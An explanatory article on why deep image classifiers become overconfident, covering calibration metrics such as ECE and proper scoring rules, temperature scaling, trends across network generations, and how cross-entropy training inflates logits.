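# Why deep networks become overconfident, and how label smoothing and mixup change their confidence

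## What does it mean for a network to be overconfident, and how is it measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Many classifiers today are deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable weights and output a probability for every class. A network is overconfident when the probabilities it gives to its answers are higher than the share of those answers that are correct. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 0.9 but only 780 are correct, it is overconfident because its accuracy on those answers is only 0.78.

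People act on the probabilities that networks report. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstruction, and of a diagnostic system that should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Both safeguards fail when the network is wrong but reports a high probability. According to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, researchers have spent about 75 years studying how well stated probabilities match outcomes. Interest among machine-learning researchers grew quickly after Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were far more overconfident than the small networks of earlier years. Newer designs only partly correct this, according to Berta, Braun and colleagues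 (2026), in *V-ECE*.

Some proposed cures for overconfidence, such as label smoothing and mixup, work during training. These two methods change the labels a network learns from, so that a label no longer puts all its probability on one class. Their effects are easiest to follow in the raw numbers the network produces.

### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

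p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax exponentiates these to get 20.09, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 23.80, to get probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts cat, and its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 0.844.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. The logit gap is the correct class's logit minus another class's logit, so it is 2 for cat against dog and 3 for cat against fox. A gap of 2 makes cat e², or about 7.4, times as probable as dog. No finite gap makes the probability of cat exactly 1.

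During training, each photograph has a target, usually a one-hot target that puts probability 1 on the labelled class and 0 on the others. For the cat, this is (1, 0, 0). The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot target is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. The cat's loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If the same logits had come from a photograph of a fox, the loss would have been 3.17. This loss is also called negative log-likelihood, or NLL, and training adjusts the weights to lower its average.

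### When confidence matches accuracy

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. A right answer at confidence 0.51 and a right answer at 0.99 count the same towards it. Calibration is the property that ties the two together. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The classifier is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are right. This definition applies to groups of predictions because a single prediction is either right or wrong, which can't show whether 0.8 was the correct confidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that one model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Calling a network "overconfident" therefore means that it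 is mostly overconfident.

Two predictions almost never have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large dip may come from a few images.

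### Expected calibration error by hand

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weights it by the share of predictions that fall there, and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions, all with confidence above 0.4, so they fall in the top three of five equal-width bins.

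| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.05. Average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy 0.73, so this classifier is overconfident.

If every confidence stays the same but 24 of the middle 30 and 49 of the top 50 predictions are correct, accuracy in those bins becomes 0.80 and 0.98. The gaps are the same size as before, so the ECE is again 0.05, but confidence is now too low. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. This is a serious omission when judging a training method meant to reduce overconfidence, since an ECE of 0.05 after using the method could mean that it did too little or too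 much.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, therefore added an overconfidence error (OE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

OE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × conf_m × max(conf_m − acc_m, 0)

The extra factor conf_m gives more weight to an excess at high confidence, where a wrong answer is most likely to do harm. For the classifier in the table, OE is 0.3 × 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.94 × 0.04, or about 0.040. The underconfident variant has an OE of zero, although its confidences are just as far from its accuracy. A low OE therefore means little without the ECE, because any method that lowers confidence enough will bring OE to zero.

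Another remedy is to drop the absolute value. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) defines a signed ECE this way, with negative values for overconfidence and positive values for underconfidence. The signed ECE equals accuracy minus average confidence regardless of the bins, so it can be calculated for any experiment that reports both. However, overconfidence on some predictions can cancel underconfidence on others, as in the last row below.

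| Classifier | Correct, by bin | Accuracy | ECE | OE | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 10, 18, 45 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.040 | −0.05 |
| Underconfident | 10, 24, 49 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Mixed | 10, 18, 49 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.021 | −0.01 |

Models that are overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others seem to be uncommon. In the experiments in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, most models were either overconfident on nearly all their predictions or underconfident on nearly all of them, and the signed and unsigned calibration errors usually had about the same magnitude.

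### Temperature scaling

If a network errs mostly in one direction, there is a cheap repair that involves no retraining. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 2, the cat's logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.629. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so cat still comes first and accuracy cannot change. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead, and T = 0.5 would lift it to 0.980. Confidence approaches 1 as T approaches zero, and 1/K as T becomes very large, where K is the number of classes.

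Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for this purpose. They choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training. The same T applies to every input, so all confidences rise or fall together. The mixed classifier in the table would gain little, since it needs lower confidence in the middle bin and higher confidence in the top one. Temperature scaling is still the benchmark that label smoothing and mixup have to meet.

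### Where ECE goes wrong

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If all 100 predictions of the mixed classifier go into a single bin, its ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.01, because overconfidence in one range offsets underconfidence in the other. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows more generally that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent calibration error but never raise it.

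Although wide bins hide real error, narrow bins add spurious error when data are limited. A perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences all lie close to 0.8 will rarely get exactly 80 of 100 test images right, so with all 100 in one bin, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 on average. Splitting the same images into ten narrow bins of ten raises the average to about 0.10.

The number of bins can even reverse a comparison. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared image networks of one family on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. After temperature scaling, ECE had an almost linear relationship with the error rate, but the number of bins determined whether ECE rose or fell as the error rate increased. They explain that chance inflates ECE less for accurate models, because their right and wrong answers vary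 less within a bin. Equal-width bins also have another weakness. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out that networks are usually so confident that one or two bins hold most of the predictions and determine the result. They prefer bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

Berta and colleagues tested how often estimators overstate calibration error. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities, so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that, like ECE, use the same test points to estimate accuracy and to measure the gap were too high in 69 to 98% of draws. Their own estimator, V-ECE, fits a correction to the probabilities on part of the test data and measures how much it helps on the rest. V-ECE and its variants were too high in 13 to 34% of draws. But plain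 ECE with equal-count bins was statistically indistinguishable from V-ECE in overall accuracy on these two-class problems, so it is still usable there. The usual 10 to 20 bins also seem reasonable. In an experiment Lane reports, cross-validation (testing each choice on data held back from the fit) selected 14 bins for 5,000 data points. It is sensible to distrust small differences in ECE, especially between papers that bin differently.

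Another limitation is that standard ECE uses only the probability of the top class. For the cat photograph, that is 0.844, and how the remaining 0.156 is divided between dog and fox has no effect. A physician, however, may care a good deal about the second most likely disease. Two stricter definitions cover the other classes. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities of each class to be right separately, and full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. The choice of definition can change how effective a method appears. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. On ImageNet, it cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015 but reduced a class-by-class version of ECE only from 0.224 to 0.181.

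The most serious flaw of ECE is that a classifier can score almost perfectly even when its confidence is useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose we replace every confidence of the overconfident classifier, whose accuracy is 0.73, with 0.73. All predictions then fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is zero. A doctor could not use these confidences to decide which cases to review, because they are all the same. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) makes this point about always predicting the average accuracy. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies, which can also reach an ECE of zero.

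### Proper scoring rules

For this reason, careful studies report NLL on test data and the Brier score alongside ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score.

NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Say an event has a true probability of 0.7. The expected NLL of a forecast q is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and rises to 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, so NLL penalises both underconfidence and overconfidence. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. Its expected value in this example is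 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so it rewards claiming certainty. Accuracy is not strictly proper, since it stays the same whether the favoured class gets 0.51 or 0.99.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and the example of the overwritten confidences shows how it differs from one. If we score each prediction only on whether it was right, and treat all confidences in a bin as equal to the bin's mean, the original classifier, with its ECE of 0.05, has a Brier score of 0.171 and an NLL of 0.52. The version that always outputs 0.73, with its ECE of zero, has a Brier score of 0.197 and an NLL of 0.58. Lower is better on both proper scores, so the original, more useful classifier ranks ahead.

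Decomposing the Brier score also shows why. Lane gives the standard decomposition of a strictly proper score into uncertainty, resolution and reliability. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the overall rate, here 0.197. Resolution is the reduction in the score from separating likely successes from likely failures, here 0.030. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, here 0.004. The original classifier's score is 0.197 − 0.030 + 0.004, so separating easy images from hard ones lowers the score by several times as much as overconfidence raises it.

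Neither score can replace ECE, because both mix calibration with accuracy, so a model may have a lower NLL simply because it gets more answers right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that ECE is easier to interpret because it lies between 0 and 1, whereas NLL has no upper limit. A single mislabeled test image can add a lot to NLL if the network gave the wrong label a probability near zero. If that probability is one in a million, the loss for the image is 13.8.

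Cross-entropy, the loss that networks train on, is a strictly proper scoring rule. Minderer and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, the model that minimizes it is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence must therefore come from training real networks on limited data with enough weights to fit every label.

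## Are deep networks still overconfident?

Many deep networks are still overconfident, but we can no longer assume that any given one is. The small networks that researchers tested in 2005 were well calibrated, but the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident. Several of the most accurate image classifiers of the 2020s are underconfident on ordinary test images, although most networks still become overconfident when the images change.

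### From small networks to deep ones

In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten kinds of learning algorithm on eight two-class problems, such as telling the letters A to M from N to Z, and trained each model on 4,000 examples. In the reliability diagrams for neural networks, the points followed the diagonal closely, and only one of the eight problems showed a slight miscalibration that rescaling could fix. The test was lenient, because they trained networks of many sizes and plotted only the best-calibrated one for each problem. But they selected boosted decision trees and support vector machines the same way, and their probabilities were still clearly distorted.

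Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of much larger networks, using 15 bins. Their best-known comparison is on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an ECE of 0.0485. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was so far above its accuracy that its ECE was 0.1653. The table shows some of their results. LeNet, ResNet and DenseNet are all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters.

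| Dataset | Network (layers) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet (5) | 0.0485 | 0.0202 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet (40) | 0.1037 | 0.0118 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet (110) | 0.1653 | 0.0126 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet (5) | 0.0302 | 0.0093 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet (110) | 0.0460 | 0.0083 |
| ImageNet | ResNet (152) | 0.0548 | 0.0186 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet (161) | 0.0628 | 0.0199 |
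| Bird species | ResNet (50) | 0.0919 | 0.0185 |
| News in 20 categories | Deep averaging network (3) | 0.0802 | 0.0411 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet (152) | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |
| Reuters news | Deep averaging network (3) | 0.0085 | 0.0091 |

Guo and colleagues describe an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 as typical. Of the 19 network-dataset pairs they tested, 11 fell in that range, and four of the five CIFAR-100 networks were above it. Old and new networks differ much less in ECE on CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but only ten classes. The ResNet's ECE there was about 0.016 higher than LeNet's, so the CIFAR-100 result alone exaggerates how much calibration had worsened.

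SVHN and Reuters are the only two datasets with an ECE below 0.01, mainly because they are easy. The networks got only 1.98% of SVHN images and 2.97% of Reuters articles wrong. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a network with an accuracy of 0.98 can be overconfident by at most 0.02 on average. Guo and colleagues found that miscalibration relative to the error rate was comparable on these datasets and the others. They linked miscalibration in general to larger networks and weaker regularization, meaning fewer constraints on how closely a network can fit its training data.

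### Accurate and well calibrated in 2021

Minderer and colleagues found that miscalibration had not grown after 2017, even as networks became larger and more accurate. They measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and on altered versions of it. The most accurate classifiers included Vision Transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and MLP-Mixers, which use only fully connected layers. Both families also had low ECE. They remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling, so their advantage was not just a better average level of confidence.

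Size still had a small effect. Within most families, the larger networks made fewer mistakes but had slightly higher ECE. For example, the larger of two ViTs had an error rate of 0.118 and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.194 and 0.010 for the smaller one. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost of this trade-off for a user who can refer low-confidence cases to a person. The larger ViT had the lower cost at every combination of error cost and referral rate they tried.

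Minderer and colleagues also tested whether more pretraining data explained the improvement. In pretraining, a network learns from a large general dataset before it is fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task of interest. They compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and a larger one had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Neither showed a steady trend as the amount of data increased. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. They therefore considered architecture the most likely explanation, since neither of the two best-calibrated families uses convolutions.

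Despite their low ECE, most of the models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. The clear exception was EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident and was the only family in the study trained with label smoothing.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, gave reasons to doubt the architectural explanation. They compared two versions each of a ViT and a ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network. One version was trained on ImageNet labels and the other with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with captions. Both CLIP versions were overconfident, and both label-trained versions were slightly underconfident. The label-trained ConvNeXt was also better calibrated than the label-trained ViT, so convolutions did not seem to be the problem.

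This comparison doesn't show which part of the training matters. The CLIP versions used different training data as well as a different objective, and their ImageNet accuracy was about 67%, compared with 85.5% for the others. CLIP also isn't always overconfident. Minderer and colleagues, who used different CLIP models, had found them well calibrated for their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports a CLIP model whose average confidence was 83.4%, below its accuracy of 88.2%. A 110-layer ResNet in the same comparison had an average confidence of 97.1%, above its accuracy of 94.6%.

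### Underconfidence on ImageNet

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a larger change when they compared the newer networks ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA with three older designs, ResNet, ViT and the Swin Transformer. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but had higher ECE, and their reliability diagrams showed underconfidence where the older networks had shown overconfidence.

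ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.77. The ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reversed the ECE ranking, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was therefore a uniform shortfall in confidence, which a temperature below 1 can remove.

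Six networks are a small sample for a claim about a whole generation, but other evidence points the same way. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) examined calibration class by class. It found that most classes were underconfident for transformers on ImageNet, whereas more than 90% were overconfident for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images.

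Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They list as possible causes architecture, pretraining data, and training protocols with heavy regularization and augmentation (training on altered copies of images), and say that separating them would require large controlled experiments. The amount of pretraining data is unlikely to be the explanation by itself, because the overconfident ViT in their study was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, essentially the same collection that the three underconfident networks used. Training recipes that soften the targets remain a plausible cause.

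### What happens when the images change

A distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the data it is used on. Hekler and colleagues tested its effects with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. As severity rose, all the networks became less accurate. ECE rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones.

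Corrupting images usually lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence, which can shrink the gap between the two if the network is underconfident and widen it if the network is overconfident. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on clean images, and corruption lowers these to 0.70 and 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, even though the network now makes more than twice as many mistakes. If a second network has the same accuracies but its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.81, its gap grows from 0.04 to 0.11.

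The results were similar on real photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. ImageNet-A is much harder because its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. The older networks' calibration became far worse on it, while the newer networks' ECE stayed about the same and ConvNeXt remained underconfident.

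Hekler and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness. Minderer and colleagues had already argued against that interpretation when they saw the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. They argued that an underconfident network just happens to be well calibrated at one level of distribution shift and is miscalibrated at milder ones.

The results after temperature scaling partly support the idea that newer networks are better calibrated under shift because they start out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean images, which raised the newer networks' confidence and removed the underconfidence that had protected them. Scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Even after scaling, the newer networks had lower ECE than the older ones under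 severe shifts, so initial underconfidence does not explain their whole advantage.

### Medical images and other datasets

ImageNet results may be a poor guide to how networks perform on a hospital's data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The datasets had 780 to 109,309 images and two to seven classes. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration did not carry over to these datasets. On all four, the convolutional networks, the older ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers.

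Corrupting the skin images raised both error and ECE for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, so the unusual stability under corruption seen on ImageNet disappeared as well. Since the architectures had not changed, Hekler and colleagues suggest that this stability came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on images similar to those in ImageNet.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same lack of transfer on a much larger scale in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, which covers 117,702 convolutional networks. For one group of designs, they ranked the networks by ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 ranking had little relation to the CIFAR-100 ranking and none to the ImageNet one. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings were negatively correlated. Choosing an architecture because it was well calibrated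 on another dataset is therefore unreliable.

### Where overconfidence is still the rule

Measurements from 2026 show that overconfidence under distribution shift remains common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, on four satellite and aerial datasets. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a final linear layer, a common way to reuse a large pretrained model. On clean images, ECE averaged 0.034 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.038 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

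Under simulated cloud at the third of five severity levels, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and ECE exceeded 0.2 for every encoder but one. Under motion blur at the same level, ECE stayed below 0.2 for 13 of the 16 encoders. Almost all the calibration errors were overconfidence, and temperature scaling on clean images could not prevent them. The most extreme ECE values came from the heaviest corruptions, which left the networks close to guessing. Nobody should rely on predictions made in those conditions, but the networks' confidence was too high to show this.

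Very high confidence is also still common on clean images. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, and 0.9996 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet. A high median does not prove overconfidence, since more than half the images may be easy. But a calibrated network would make only about two mistakes in 5,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.9996.

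Convolutional networks trained from scratch on small datasets with one-hot targets are still usually overconfident on clean test images. Their overconfidence tends to be largest when they fit the training images but make many mistakes on new ones, as on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, standard ResNets and early ViTs are usually mildly overconfident, while recent networks trained with a combination of large-scale pretraining, heavy augmentation and strong regularization are often underconfident. Under a strong distribution shift, nearly all of these networks are overconfident, except those that were underconfident enough to begin with.

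## Why does training to low cross-entropy push confidence above accuracy?

Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, minimizing it would produce a calibrated network if the data were unlimited. Training instead lowers the average loss on a fixed set of examples with one label each, and a large network can memorize those labels. It can then keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, even though its accuracy on new data has almost stopped improving.

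### The gradient on the logits

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss changes with each weight and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The weights affect cross-entropy only through the logits, so the gradient on the logits shows where training is heading. For a target t, cross-entropy is −Σ_k t_k ln p_k. Writing out p_k as a softmax turns this into

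L = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k t_k z_k

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. The derivative of the second is t_k. The gradient is therefore the output minus the target:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

For the cat photograph, the output was (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) and the target (1, 0, 0), so the gradient on the logits is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, which raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. It would stop only if the output equalled the target, and softmax never outputs exactly 1 for finite logits. Even when the cat logit is 10 above both others, its gradient is about −0.0001.

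With unlimited data, the same formula produces calibrated predictions. Suppose the training set contains many photographs identical to this one, of which 70% carry the label cat, 20% dog and 10% fox. The average gradient is then p − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is zero when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 1.25 and the fox logit by 1.95. Training settles at those finite gaps, where the output matches the true probabilities.

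Real training sets rarely contain the same input with different labels. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) analyses an idealized dataset that contains every possible input but only one label for each, drawn at random from the true probabilities. A network flexible enough to fit each input separately reaches the lowest cross-entropy by assigning probability 1 to the label drawn for it. If the label drawn for the cat photograph was fox, the network learns to assign probability 1 to fox.

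Confidence also rises on examples that the network already gets right. With a one-hot target, the loss depends only on the logit gaps g_j between the correct class and each other class:

L = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j))

Doubling all three logits for the cat doubles its gaps from 2 and 3 to 4 and 6, and its loss drops from 0.17 to 0.02. If the label had been fox, the gaps would have been negative, and doubling them would have raised the loss from 3.17 to 6.02. Mistakes on the training set therefore limit how large the logits grow. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every example.

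### A two-class example

Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right but only 90% of test examples. For simplicity, let its two logits differ by the same amount m on every example. A correct answer then has a loss of ln(1 + e^−m). A wrong answer has a logit gap of −m and a loss of ln(1 + e^m), which equals m + ln(1 + e^−m). Averaging gives

training loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

test loss = ln(1 + e^−m) + 0.1m

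The training loss keeps falling as m grows. The derivative of the test loss is 0.1 − 1/(1 + e^m), which is zero when 1 + e^m = 10, or m = ln 9. At that point confidence is 0.90, the same as test accuracy.

| m | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2.2 (ln 9) | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.082 |
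| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 0.098 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

As m increases, the network goes from underconfident to perfectly calibrated to overconfident, while its answers stay the same. Its ECE levels off at 0.10 because confidence cannot exceed 1, but its test loss keeps rising by about 0.1 for each unit of m. Wrong answers cause the whole increase. Between m = 2.2 and m = 6, the loss on each correct answer falls from 0.105 to 0.002, while the loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.3 to 6.0.

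### How fast the logits grow

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that this growth is unavoidable for a linear classifier on separable data, meaning data that some weight vector w* classifies without a mistake. Every training example contributes a negative term to the gradient of the loss along w*, because w* gives every example a positive score and the loss always falls as the score rises. A sum of negative terms can't be zero, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps still brings the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if the weights grow without limit.

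They grow slowly, however. In the two-class example, the gradient on m is close to e^−m when m is large, so each step adds less than the one before, and m grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t. Soudry and colleagues show that the whole weight vector also grows this way, approaching ln t times the maximum-margin separator, the classifier that leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples. The training loss falls like 1/t. If the maximum-margin separator gets at least one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually rises like ln t.

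Doubling the length of training thus adds only about 0.69 to m, but many networks train long past the point where they have fitted the labels. Soudry and colleagues followed a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set):

| Epoch | Norm of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
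| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while the network made fewer mistakes. If wrong answers accounted for nearly all of the final loss, as in the two-class example, their average loss was about 13. That corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

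Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should watch validation error and ignore rising validation loss, since the network is not getting worse. That is sound advice for someone who only needs the predicted class, but the network is getting worse for anyone who uses its probabilities.

Their theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cites later theory that extends the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the outputs by a power of that constant. It also explains that, as long as the predicted class stays the same, confidence increases with the gap between that class's logit and each other class's. As these gaps grow, an overconfident bin therefore adds more to the ECE unless its accuracy also improves. This is an idealization, because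 real networks change some of their predictions as they train.

### Test loss and test error in real training

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250. Test error and test loss, measured as negative log-likelihood (NLL), both dropped immediately. NLL then rose for the rest of training, while error fell from 29% to 27%. They describe this as overfitting to NLL without overfitting to accuracy, and suggest that the network gains accuracy at the expense of good probabilities.

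In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked test NLL separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. From epoch 150, when they lowered the learning rate, average test NLL and ECE both rose markedly. The increase in NLL came only from misclassified images, while NLL on correctly classified images kept falling. The network was becoming more confident in all its answers, right or wrong, as in the two-class example.

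In their final CIFAR-10 results, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy got 4.95% of test images wrong and had an ECE of 0.0435. That is close to the 0.0495 it would have had if it had been completely certain of every answer.

### Stopping earlier

If overconfidence comes from training past the lowest test loss, stopping there should prevent it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, proving that a two-class model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on its output alone would lower its expected loss on new data. The network in the example fails this condition at m = 6, where replacing every 0.998 with 0.90 would cut its test loss from 0.60 to 0.33. At m = ln 9, no such adjustment helps, although the network still gets 10% of its answers wrong.

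The model also has to be flexible enough to make such adjustments. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Inputs from the first class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs from the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1. No such curve can match these jumps, so logistic regression is overconfident in the overlap and underconfident outside it, even with unlimited data. Deep networks can represent such corrections with a few extra layers.

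Błasiok and colleagues therefore attribute the poor calibration of older image classifiers to small datasets. Training a network until it fits every label minimizes the training loss, which is very different from minimizing the test loss on a small dataset but nearly the same on a huge one. This fits the good calibration that Minderer and colleagues found in 2021. They saw no steady benefit from more pretraining data when they compared BiT networks, but they made that comparison after temperature scaling, which would already have removed any uniform overconfidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) adds that developers of language models usually stop training before test loss rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue because they care about test error.

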